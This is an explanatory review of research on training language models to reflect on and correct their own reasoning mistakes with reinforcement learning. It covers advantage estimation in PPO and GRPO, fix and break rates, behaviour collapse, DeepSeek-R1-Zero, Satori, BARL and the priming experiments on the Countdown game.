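# Training Language Models to Reflect and Self-Correct with Reinforcement Learning: Restart States, Balanced Trajectories and Reflection Rewards

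## Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and what self-correction means

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt a task, scoring the result, and making whatever led to a good score more likely. It has become a standard way to improve large language models, the systems behind chatbots, at mathematics, programming and logic, where a computer can often check the answer. The reward usually depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Models trained on that reward get better at reasoning problems, but often don't get better at finding and fixing their own mistakes.

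Researchers have tried several remedies, sometimes together. They start some training attempts from the model's own partial solutions instead of the bare problem, balance correct and incorrect partial solutions, and give extra reward for successful correction or useful reflection. *Satori* (Shen, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combines all three in a 7-billion-parameter model of the same name, trained on mathematics. The model first imitates about 10,000 worked demonstrations and then learns by reinforcement, partly by restarting in the middle of earlier attempts.

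### One problem through one training step

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) includes a solution in which the model makes an arithmetic error. The problem is to find the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. Substituting 2 for n gives 4 × 6 × 8 = 192, which is 27 × 7 + 3, so the answer is 3. The model reaches 192 but then gives the remainder as 1.

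A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, and appends it to the text. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the *policy*, the *state* is the problem plus everything the model has written so far, and the *action* is the next piece of text. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, treat each token as an action, while Shen and colleagues treat a whole reasoning step as one. Either way, the next state is the old text with the new piece added to the end. A *trajectory* is one complete attempt, from the problem statement to the final answer, and a *partial solution* is a trajectory cut off before the end.

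Suppose the policy samples four attempts at the remainder problem, and only one of them ends in 3. A checker gives each attempt an *outcome reward* of 1 if its final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The checker ignores the working, so an attempt that reaches 3 through two errors that cancel also earns 1, and an attempt that is correct up to 192 but then makes an error earns 0.

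Real training does the same thing on a larger scale. At each training step, the Chinese company DeepSeek had its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero make 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or 512 attempts in total, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a simple rule could check it. The company left proofs out of the mathematics data because their correctness is hard to determine. It also skipped the usual fine-tuning on demonstrations and applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, an approach now called *zero-RL*.

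After the attempts are scored, the update changes the model's parameters to make some of the sampled text more probable and some less. Raw rewards are a poor guide to how large these changes should be. With rewards of 1 and 0, a correct attempt makes its own text more probable and a wrong attempt has no effect. Shen and colleagues score a correct answer 0 and a wrong one −1. Used directly, those rewards would give a correct attempt no effect and make the text of a wrong one less probable. Both scales carry the same information, so the update should not depend on which one is used.

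The remedy is to subtract a *baseline*, an estimate of the reward to expect from the state in question. What remains is the *advantage*: how much better the attempt did than expected. If the policy solves the remainder problem a quarter of the time, the baseline is 0.25, a correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75, and a wrong one has −0.25. On the 0 and −1 scale the baseline is −0.75 and the advantages come out the same. The update then follows the policy gradient,

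$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to action aₜ in state sₜ. The gradient of its logarithm is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action likelier, and the advantage Aₜ sets the size and sign of the move.

Subtracting a baseline makes the updates less noisy, and it does not bias them as long as the baseline does not depend on the action chosen. In the short proof given by Liu and colleagues, the baseline's contribution, averaged over all possible next tokens, equals the baseline times the gradient of the sum of their probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero.

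The advantage of a correct answer depends on which state the baseline is estimated from. The policy may succeed 25% of the time from the bare problem, but only 5% of the time from a partial solution that already contains the line "192 leaves remainder 1". A recovery from that partial solution therefore has an advantage of 0.95, compared with 0.75 for a correct attempt from the beginning.

### PPO and GRPO

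The expected reward has to be estimated, and the two most common algorithms do this differently. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), introduced in 2017, trains a second network, the value model, to predict the eventual reward from any state. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds substantial memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that it is also hard to train well here, because the reward usually arrives only at the last token, but the value model has to be accurate at every token before it.

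Shao and colleagues therefore introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without a value model. The policy samples a group of G attempts at the same problem, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation. For attempt i with reward rᵢ,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

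The four attempts at the remainder problem have rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Had two of the four been correct, the advantages would have been 1 and −1. (This is the standard deviation that divides by the number of attempts, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes it out. Dividing by one less would give 1.5 and −0.5 in the first case.)

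If all four attempts are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. *RePO* (2025) lists this among GRPO's weaknesses, most noticeable on problems that are far too easy or far too hard.

The division by the standard deviation is contentious. In a group of 16 attempts, a correct attempt gets an advantage of 1 if 8 are correct and 3.87 if it is the only correct one. Without the division, these advantages would be 0.5 and 0.94, so the division roughly doubles the relative weight of the rare success. Liu and colleagues regard this as a bias towards problems that are nearly always or nearly never solved. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, drops this division and also the division by response length, which had softened the penalty on long wrong answers. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), on reasoning about video, still uses the original normalisation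 within the group.

Both algorithms also limit how much one update can change the policy. They take the ratio of each token's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and clip it so that a large change brings no further gain in the objective. Many versions add a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference model, though *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations leave it out.

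For self-correction, the important difference between PPO and GRPO is how finely they assign credit. PPO's value model can in principle estimate a lower expected reward after the line with a mistake and a higher one after the line that corrects it. GRPO with an outcome reward gives every token of an attempt the same advantage, so in a successful attempt it reinforces the mistake and the correction equally. Satori uses PPO and DeepSeek-R1 uses GRPO.

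### Reflection, correction and feedback

*Reflection* is text in which the model examines its earlier reasoning, whether or not anything changes. *Self-correction* is changing a wrong answer or step to a right one without outside feedback. Shen and colleagues illustrate both with the sum 1 + 1. The model writes 3, then reflects with something like "Wait, let me verify", then corrects itself by replacing 3 with 2. Counting the word "wait" measures reflection at most, because a model can also write "wait" and then confirm the 3, or replace a correct 2 with a wrong answer.

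A model can correct itself within one answer or in a second attempt. Within one answer to the remainder problem, it would write that 192 leaves remainder 1, check that 27 × 7 is 189, and finish with 3. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reflection is of this kind. Kumar and colleagues study second attempts with their method SCoRe, which rewards turning a wrong attempt into a right one. In that setting, the model first submits 1 as its answer. It then receives a fixed instruction that there might be an error in the solution above, and writes a new solution, this time replacing 8 by 1 before multiplying, getting 24, and ending at 3. The instruction is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong, so it doesn't reveal which.

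Second attempts are much easier to study than corrections within a single answer, because they give researchers two complete answers to grade. Within a single answer, researchers have to decide which intermediate line counts as the first answer. The boundary between the two is not always clear, because Satori sometimes reflects midway through a solution and sometimes finishes one, reflects, and starts a second attempt unprompted in the same output. Shen and colleagues measured only the unprompted second attempts.

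The source of the feedback matters at least as much. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) uses the term *intrinsic self-correction* for correction in which the model has only its own output to work from. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey, lists other sources of feedback, including code execution, proof assistants, search engines, human comments, stronger models and the ground-truth answers themselves. Using ground-truth answers can make a method look far better than it is. If a test harness asks for another attempt only when the first answer was wrong, the model can never change a right answer to a wrong one, and it doesn't have to decide whether there is anything to fix, which is the hardest part of the task. Correction still counts as intrinsic when a checker is used only to assign rewards during training, as in the work of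 Kumar and colleagues, where the model doesn't see the checker's verdicts at test time.

### Measuring fixes and breaks

When a model attempts every problem twice, the basic measures are its accuracy on the first attempt and its accuracy on the second. The net gain is the second accuracy minus the first. Because it combines corrections with new errors, two more rates measure these separately. The *fix rate* is the share of wrong first answers that the model changes to right ones, and the *break rate* is the share of right first answers that it changes to wrong ones. An invented test of 100 problems shows how the two rates affect the net gain.

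| | Right at second attempt | Wrong at second attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first attempt | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong at first attempt | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The model fixes 10 of the 40 answers that were wrong at first, a fix rate of 25%, and breaks 6 of the 60 that were right, a break rate of 10%. Accuracy rises from 60% to 64%. Many papers would instead report 10% fixed and 6% broken, as shares of all 100 problems. Dividing the share fixed by the share wrong at first (10 / 40) gives the fix rate, and dividing the share broken by the share right at first (6 / 60) gives the break rate.

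Self-correction results can look very different depending on whether changed answers are counted as a share of all questions or only of those the model first got right or wrong. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The model changed right answers to wrong ones on 8.5% of all questions, but it had only 11% right to begin with, so its break rate was 77%. It changed wrong answers to right ones on 11% of all questions, a fix rate of 12%. Accuracy rose to 13.5%, which was not a statistically significant gain. This looks more like drawing new answers to questions the model mostly cannot do than like correction.

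Sometimes the denominators change within a single sentence. Kumar and colleagues found that the accuracy of the untrained Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, fell from 52.6% to 41.4% on competition mathematics when it was asked to correct itself. It fixed 4.6% of all problems and broke 15.8%, which means it fixed 9.7% of its wrong first answers and broke 30% of its correct ones. The accompanying text gives 9.5% for the fixes, evidently as a share of the wrong first answers, and 15.8% for the breaks, as a share of all problems.

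Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, use the rates proper, though they report the share of right answers kept, which is one minus the break rate. They also derive the identity that ties the measures together. Writing a₁ and a₂ for the two accuracies, f for the fix rate and b for the break rate,

$$a_2 = a_1(1 - b) + (1 - a_1)f$$

A second attempt therefore raises accuracy only if f / b is larger than a₁ / (1 − a₁). The fix rate has to be more than 1.5 times the break rate at 60% first-attempt accuracy and more than nine times at 90%, so it is harder for strong models to gain from a second attempt. Yang and colleagues found that on grade-school word problems, GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, fixed 23.9% of its wrong answers and broke only 3.2% of its right ones, but its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. The small open model Llama3-8B-Instruct broke 8.3% of its right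 answers but gained seven percentage points, because it started at 71% and fixed 44.9% of its wrong ones.

The same identity applies to repeated rounds of self-correction. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) assumes that the two rates, f and b, stay constant from round to round, so accuracy settles at f / (f + b) whatever the starting accuracy. For the invented test, that is 0.25 / 0.35, or about 71%.

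Shen and colleagues use another denominator. Of the answers whose correctness changed on the second attempt, they report the share that went from wrong to right. In the invented test that is 10 out of 16, or 62.5%. For Satori on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, it is 61%. Converting that 61% into a fix rate requires knowing how many answers changed in correctness and how many were wrong to begin with. A model that fixes 5 problems in 100 and breaks 3 scores the same 62.5% as one that fixes 50 and breaks 30.

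## Why rewarding correct answers does not by itself teach self-correction

Rewarding correct final answers encourages a model to revise its work only if revising makes more of those answers correct. In a model not trained to self-correct, revising often lowers accuracy. When Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4% at the second attempt. It changed about 30% of its right answers to wrong ones, so it had to fix a third of its wrong answers to keep its accuracy from falling, and it fixed only about 10%. Maintaining accuracy is even harder when 90% of first attempts are right. A model that then got 30% of its right answers wrong would lose accuracy even if it fixed every wrong one, and a model that fixed 10% of its wrong answers would lose accuracy if it got more than about 1% of its right ones wrong.

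### What the reward encourages

Suppose training rewards the final answer after two attempts. The quickest way for this Gemini model to increase its reward is to stop revising. If it always repeated its first answer, accuracy at the second attempt would rise from 41.4% to 52.6%, and copying text from the context is easy for a language model. To gain the same 11 points through better correction, it would have to fix 33% of its wrong first answers instead of 10%. The best policy would keep all the current corrections and leave every right answer unchanged, reaching 57.2%, but the model would have to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

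The incentive to correct also shrinks as training improves the model's first attempts. In *Confident First, Reflective Second*, a paper on models that answer questions about videos, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that with fix rate f and break rate b, an extra point of first-attempt accuracy raises final accuracy by only 1 − f − b points, because correction would have fixed some of those answers anyway. For the untrained Gemini model, the gain is 0.6 points. An extra point on the fix rate adds 0.47 points to final accuracy when the model gets 52.6% right at first, but only 0.1 points when it gets 90% right, and nothing on problems that it always solves at the first attempt. The incentive depends on accuracy on the training problems, which can be much higher than accuracy on new ones.

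### Two solutions that earn the same reward

Given 100 training problems, one policy might solve all 100 at the first attempt and then repeat its answers. Another might solve 60 at the first attempt, then correct the other 40 at the second while keeping the 60 right. Both end with 100 correct final answers, so they earn the same reward if only final answers count. If the reward adds up both attempts, as in the general objective of Kumar and colleagues, the first policy earns 200 and the second 160.

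Kumar and colleagues argue that a large model may learn to give a good first answer and then leave it unchanged, since this is optimal on the training set, and that only self-correction generalises to new problems. The second claim is too strong, because better first attempts also generalise. However, a model that never revises its answers cannot correct the mistakes it makes on new problems.

They tested the argument with Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The model made two attempts at each problem, and they rewarded only the second, which ought to favour correction. Accuracy rose at both attempts, but the gap between them did not. The first attempt improved without any reward of its own, presumably because the same parameters produce both attempts, so whatever helps the model solve a problem the second time also helps the first time. Meanwhile, the model quickly learned to leave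 most of its answers unchanged. That is hard to undo, because a policy that rarely proposes a different answer rarely samples a successful correction, and the update then has nothing to reinforce. Kumar and colleagues call this *behaviour collapse*. (Their remedy, SCoRe, reached 60.0% at the first attempt and 64.4% at the second.)

In another run, the model trained on single attempts only. Its first-attempt accuracy rose to 61.8%, but accuracy fell to 59.4% when it was asked to correct itself, a net loss of 12 problems out of 500. Before training, the loss was 11.2 percentage points, so ordinary outcome reward removed most of the damage from revising, even though training included no second attempts, but it did not make revising useful. The two accuracies alone don't show whether the loss shrank because the model spoiled fewer correct answers or because it fixed more wrong ones.

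*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) is more optimistic about reinforcement learning. It divides the policy into two components, one that writes solutions and one that decides whether to accept or revise them. It argues mathematically that the reward gives both a balanced training signal, and claims that supervised fine-tuning does not develop the second component properly. This argument is compatible with the collapse that Kumar and colleagues observed. If most revisions make solutions worse, the right decision is to accept almost every solution, and a model can learn to do this well without learning to correct anything.

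The outcome can be different when the second attempt has information that the first lacked. Lin and colleagues' video model, built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, first answers from a low-resolution preview and up to eight sharper frames, and can then retrieve more frames before revising. Training on outcome reward moved the net gain from revising from −0.3 to +0.5 points on the benchmark Video-MME, while first-answer accuracy barely changed (60.4% before, 60.3% after). This is the reverse of what happened to Gemini, though the effect is small. If the first look misses the decisive frame, the model cannot reliably answer well at first, so never changing the answer is no longer an equally good solution. Because the model can look at new frames, this is also not intrinsic self-correction.

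### The Markov argument

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Markovian*, make a more general argument that does not depend on a separate second attempt. In a Markov decision process, the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, so an optimal policy can ignore earlier steps. When the rewards are known and fixed, there is always an optimal policy that takes a single best action in each state. They prove that such a policy need not reflect, since reflection is useful after a wrong step and this policy never takes one. A wrong step and its correction also use tokens, so if tokens are limited or later rewards count for less, making and correcting a mistake earns at most as much reward as avoiding it. If length does not affect the reward, the two can earn the same, which Zhang and colleagues offer as a partial explanation of why reflection appears at all.

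An experiment illustrates the theorem. A model trained with GRPO for several passes over the data, with only 32 tokens allowed per response, learned to skip the reasoning and write only the final answer. Its accuracy on the training problems eventually matched that of a model allowed 1,024 tokens, but it did poorly on new problems. The experiment shows that a policy can earn just as much training reward by memorising answers as by reasoning, but not that ordinary training finds such a policy, because a 32-token limit leaves hardly any room for reasoning.

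Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, prove a similar result and also study how the policy changes before it becomes optimal. They define a thought as an action that brings no reward and changes only the agent's internal "thought state". If later rewards count for less, an optimal policy never includes a thought, because it could take the eventual action at once. But training starts from a policy that is not optimal, and they prove that a step of policy improvement replaces an action with a thought only if the current policy does better from the new thought state than from the old one.

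In one example, a corridor has ten positions and a reward at the right-hand end. The initial policy walks away from the reward in one thought state and towards it in the other. After one round of improvement, the policy first switches to the better thought state and then walks right. After four rounds, it still switches first when it is far from the reward, but walks straight there when it is close. After ten rounds, it no longer switches thought state at any position.

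Thinking is therefore temporary in the corridor, where the policy only has to learn the right direction at ten positions. A language model would have to learn the right next step for every problem, including ones it has never seen. On hard problems, thinking may never stop being useful to it, so a theorem about the optimal policy is weak evidence about what a real training run will produce.

### Testing the four-leaf tree

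Zhang and colleagues use a small tree to show why reflection can help at test time. The root has two branches, each ending in two leaves. One of the four leaves, each equally likely, carries a reward of 1. A policy that commits to one leaf has an expected return of 1/4. An adaptive policy rules out each leaf that gives no reward and tries another until it finds the right one, so its expected return is 1. With d levels of branching, the expected returns are 1/2ᵈ and 1, so the adaptive policy's advantage grows exponentially with depth.

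The adaptive policy depends on feedback that a language model does not get. When a model writes down a wrong candidate answer at test time, nothing tells it that the reward was zero. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the reward is unavailable at test time and assume that the trained parameters stand in for it. In other words, the model has to judge its own candidates. Suppose that it always recognises the right leaf but also accepts half of the wrong leaves that it visits. It then reaches the second leaf half the time it needs to, the third a quarter of the time and the fourth an eighth of the time, and its expected return is

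$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8}\right) \approx 0.47$$

If the model accepts the first leaf it visits, its return is 1/4 again. The whole advantage of reflecting comes from being able to detect errors, which the tree example assumes the model can do.

The contrast between a policy with a memory and one without also fits language models badly. A model's state is all the text so far, including abandoned attempts, so an ordinary policy can already avoid an answer it has tried. In a footnote, Zhang and colleagues reply that the full history would also contain past rewards, but the model does not receive those at test time. Even in the tree, the figure of 1/4 is too low for some policies without a memory. A policy that returns to the root after each failure and picks a leaf at random gets four chances in the time the adaptive policy needs to check all four leaves,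 so it succeeds with probability 1 − (3/4)⁴, or about 68%.

The argument still holds, but only to the extent that the model can memorise its training problems. Each problem has one fixed answer, and a model that sees the problem often enough can learn that answer directly, without learning to check its work. On a new problem the model is uncertain, and checking may help. Kumar and colleagues make a similar argument.

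### BARL: training with several possible answers

The algorithm that Zhang and colleagues propose, BARL (Bayes-Adaptive RL for LLM Reasoning), brings some of that uncertainty into training. For each problem, the model makes five attempts, and the algorithm collects their final answers. Each of these answers, together with the reference answer, serves as a hypothesis about what the right answer is. BARL cuts each attempt into steps of 128 tokens and gives step aₜ a value proportional to

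$$\sum_i Q_i(s_t, a_t)\;\pi(y_i \mid s_t)\;\prod_{k<t} e^{-\beta\,|r_k - r_{i,k}|}$$

Here Qᵢ is the step's expected reward if the answer yᵢ is treated as correct. The second factor is the probability that the model would give yᵢ if it had to answer now. The third compares two *progress rewards* for every earlier step. rₖ is how much step k raised the model's probability of giving the reference answer, and rᵢ,ₖ is how much it raised the probability of yᵢ. A wrong candidate loses weight if the earlier steps made it more likely without making the reference answer more likely. A step towards a plausible wrong answer can therefore earn some credit at first, but the credit shifts to other candidates as the mismatch grows. The constant β, which is 1 in the main experiments, sets how fast this happens.

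A toy task shows the intended effect. A small network has to write the token in its prompt three times in a row within 29 steps, using only the tokens 0, 1 and 2. The prompt is always 0 or 1 in training and 2 in the test. A network trained with ordinary reinforcement learning memorised the two training solutions and failed the test. A network trained with BARL learned to try new triplets after earlier ones failed, and its test accuracy rose along with its training accuracy. However, an attempt ends as soon as it succeeds, so a continuing attempt signals to the network that its earlier triplets were wrong, and a language model working on a mathematics problem gets no such signal.

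Zhang and colleagues tested BARL on real mathematics problems against GRPO and a method that adds the progress reward to the outcome reward. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of small open models from 2024 and early 2025 on four benchmarks over three training runs.

| Starting model | Untrained | GRPO | Progress reward | BARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 25.6 | 58.4 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
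| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 38.4 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 65.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52.5 | 58.9 | 58.7 | 59.3 |

BARL has the best average each time, but it beats the progress reward by only 0.6 or 0.7 points. On the two Qwen models, the progress reward alone accounts for more than half of the gain over GRPO. In tests on the smallest model, however, BARL needed up to 50% fewer tokens than GRPO and up to 39% fewer than the progress reward for its level of accuracy.

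These results don't measure self-correction, because they don't include how often the model fixes wrong answers or breaks correct ones. Judging by keywords, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model reflected more often than the BARL-trained one, but it was much less accurate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that how often a model reflects matters less than how much reflecting helps. Their results fit that conclusion, but are evidence that BARL makes reasoning more efficient, not that it teaches self-correction.

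### Reflection can disappear early in training

If a model reflects badly at the start, outcome reward encourages it to reflect less. During Satori's reinforcement learning, the average response became shorter over the first 200 steps, then began to lengthen. After examining the responses, Shen and colleagues attribute the initial shortening to the model's inability to use reflection at that stage. Reinforcement learning may then favour going straight to the answer without redundant reflection. Later, as the model gets better at correcting itself, longer responses become worthwhile.

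Satori's answers may have become shorter early in reinforcement learning because it dropped second attempts. Before this training, 79% of its second attempts on MATH500 that changed whether the answer was correct went from right to wrong, compared with 39% afterward. Dropping the second attempt would therefore have raised the reward at the start, as it would have for Gemini. However, the fall in average length does not show which text disappeared. The later growth in length cannot be attributed to outcome reward alone, because Satori also trained from restart states and received extra rewards.

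In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, responses got shorter throughout training on most benchmarks with GRPO, the progress reward and BARL. All three starting models already reflected a lot, with little effect, and training limited each response to 1,024 tokens. When Zhang and colleagues applied BARL to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which initially reflected less, responses got shorter at first and then longer, as they did in Satori.

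### When outcome reward increases reflection

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known evidence that rewarding correct answers may be enough. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model was rewarded only for answering correctly and for using the required format. During training, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer. DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

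DeepSeek called this sudden increase an "aha moment", taking the phrase from a response by an intermediate version of the model. The task was to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. After some algebra, the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation. The algebra DeepSeek shows before the interruption is correct, and the model's second attempt begins by repeating it. The example therefore shows the model reflecting, but not correcting an error.

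The word counts have similar limits. Longer responses contain more words of every kind, and the counted words include "but" and "however". DeepSeek also raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point. "Wait" became common around the same time, so the longer limit may explain part of its increase. Liu and colleagues later ran R1-Zero on 500 competition problems and found that more self-reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. R1-Zero is good evidence that a model can come to reflect more when the reward covers only correctness and format, but these results don't show how many of its own errors it fixes.

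More recently, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, applied zero-RL to a larger pretrained model, with a trillion parameters, again rewarding only correctness and format. After the first stage of training, the model scored 84.2% on AIME 2026. They report that it began to check its own work without any instruction or demonstration.

The limit on response length helps to explain why these runs went differently from the others. Tang and colleagues doubled the limit every 800 steps, from about 4,000 tokens to about 64,000, and chose a form of the update that gives longer correct responses more influence. In a comparison on a smaller model with 104 billion parameters, an algorithm that weights whole responses instead of single tokens produced little growth in length, although the rewards and data were the same. Raising the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens on the smaller model made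 responses much longer but hardly increased the reward. Still, a tight limit, such as the 1,024 tokens in the BARL experiments, restricts how much reflection can grow.

R1-Zero also had less opportunity to memorise answers. DeepSeek trained it for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or 1.6 passes over about 200,000 different questions, so most questions appeared only once or twice. Each was therefore almost new to the model, and a habit of checking that helps on new problems could also earn reward in training. Judging by the model's initial 15.6% on AIME, the questions were also hard for it at first, which left many wrong answers to fix. The argument that a model can learn the right answers and change nothing is much stronger when training repeats a small set of problems many times.

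Finally, reinforcement learning can only strengthen reflection that the model already produces occasionally, and only if that reflection raises the chance of a correct answer. Hanna and Corrado derive this condition for thinking in general, and the untrained Gemini model did not meet it when asked for a second attempt. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek's pretrained model reflected before any reinforcement learning. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) notes that the starting rate of checking is missing for the trillion-parameter model, so it is unclear how much of the checking was new.

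## Where reflective behaviour comes from: pretraining and demonstrations

A model first learns to reflect from text, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen the behaviour. This text appears in the pretraining data, the huge collection of documents from which the model first learns to predict the next token, and in the demonstrations on which researchers later fine-tune it. A *base model* is one that has finished pretraining but has not yet been fine-tuned. Most of the base models in this section are small open models from 2024 and 2025.

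### Reflection in base models

Liu and colleagues gave 500 competition questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. Some of the base model's answers contained "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". The model interrupted its answer to a question about the first 15 rows of Pascal's triangle with "awkward silence" and "Wait, I'm overthinking", then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows.

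Liu and colleagues counted reflection in several base models using two detectors and kept only the cases that both flagged. One detector searched for 15 phrases such as "recheck" and "think again", but not "wait" or "try again", which produced too many false positives. The other was a language model, GPT-4o-mini, which read and classified each response. The phrase search wrongly flagged "increase k and check again", which was only an instruction to try the next value of k. GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged an answer that had only moved from 496 to 492 while looking for a multiple of both 3 and 4. Liu and colleagues counted a question if at least one of eight responses to it contained reflection, so the totals don't give the share of responses with reflection.

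The wording differed between model families. Qwen2.5 models used "re-evaluate" and "re-examine", which never appeared in the DeepSeek models' responses, and Llama models often used "think again". Liu and colleagues suspect the differences come from the pretraining data.

### Planted mistakes during pretraining

A base model may be able to react to mistakes but rarely notice the ones it makes. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) therefore supplied the mistakes. It tested 40 checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from the pretraining of the open OLMo-2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Each checkpoint received a question and reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, followed by "Wait,", and had to continue from there. The questions came from six datasets covering mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge. In one version of the test, most of the wrong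 reasoning came from correct solutions into which a stronger model had introduced small errors. The other version used the model's own failed attempts at questions that every checkpoint of that size had answered wrongly.

The checkpoints recovered from planted errors at least once in 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and dataset, and from their own errors at least once in 154. This threshold is easy to meet, since the planted version of the word-problem set GSM8K alone has 9,070 items. The paper describes the second result as self-correction in about 64.2% of "task attempts", but that figure is the share of combinations with at least one recovery (154 of 240).

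With planted errors, accuracy rose with the logarithm of pretraining compute, with an average correlation of 0.76. With the models' own errors, the share of responses that explicitly pointed out a mistake also rose clearly, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.88 depending on the dataset. Accuracy rose less consistently, with correlations between 0.09 and 0.69. More pretraining therefore made the models more likely to point out a mistake, but didn't reliably make them better at correcting it. Explicit reflection can appear very early in pretraining. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote "Wait, we forgot the cow!" after a planted error when it had been trained on 198 billion tokens, about a twentieth of its eventual total.

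Essential AI also varied the prompt on one dataset, a cleaned-up version of GSM8K. Without "Wait,", later checkpoints still recovered more often than earlier ones, usually without mentioning the error. With "Wait, I made a mistake", they did much better. Accuracy with the bare "Wait," fell between the two and was close to a weighted average,

$$\text{acc}_{\text{Wait}} = e \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{mistake}} + (1 - e)\cdot \text{acc}_{\text{none}}$$

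where e is the share of responses that explicitly reflect after "Wait,", acc_mistake is the accuracy when the prompt admits the mistake, and acc_none is the accuracy from silent recovery when there is no added prompt. When "Wait," led a model to reflect explicitly, it did about as well as if the prompt had told it that there was a mistake.

The reasoning in these tests always contained a mistake, so a model that distrusted whatever came before "Wait," would do well. The tests can't measure a break rate because they contain no correct reasoning for the model to spoil. The researchers also wrote the "Wait," themselves. The results are therefore good evidence that pretraining teaches models how to continue after that word, but they don't show whether a model will write it unprompted.

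### Qwen, Llama and the Countdown game

If reinforcement learning depends on what the base model already does, the same training should affect different base models differently. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

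Both models were poor at the game to begin with. After 250 steps of PPO, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%. Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate from around step 30. Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to look for four behaviours in the responses:

- verification, or checking a result
- backtracking, or giving up an approach that isn't working
- setting subgoals
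- working backwards from the target

Before training, Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama, and its improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking. Llama rarely verified or backtracked at any point. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B also rarely backtracked, so size alone did not close the gap.

This comparison can't show that the behaviours caused the improvement, since Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways. Gandhi and colleagues therefore *primed* the models, fine-tuning them on demonstrations before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, wrote the demonstrations, which were Countdown solutions showing chosen combinations of the behaviours, always including backtracking. The primed Llama improved substantially under the same reinforcement learning and matched or exceeded the unprimed Qwen.

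Two control datasets tested whether extra length alone was enough. One contained empty reasoning, and the other contained as many placeholder tokens as the real demonstrations had tokens. After priming on either dataset, Llama scored only about 30–35%, roughly the same as without priming. Empty reasoning also harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the behaviours it had started with.

In another control, the demonstrations showed all four behaviours but every solution was wrong. Llama did as well after priming on these as after priming on correct solutions. The demonstrations therefore had to make it try things, check them and change course, but didn't have to teach it the answers. The outcome reward could then reinforce the attempts in which this worked. However, a failed Countdown solution may still contain many correct checks that a combination misses the target, so the result doesn't show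 that a model can learn from bad checking.

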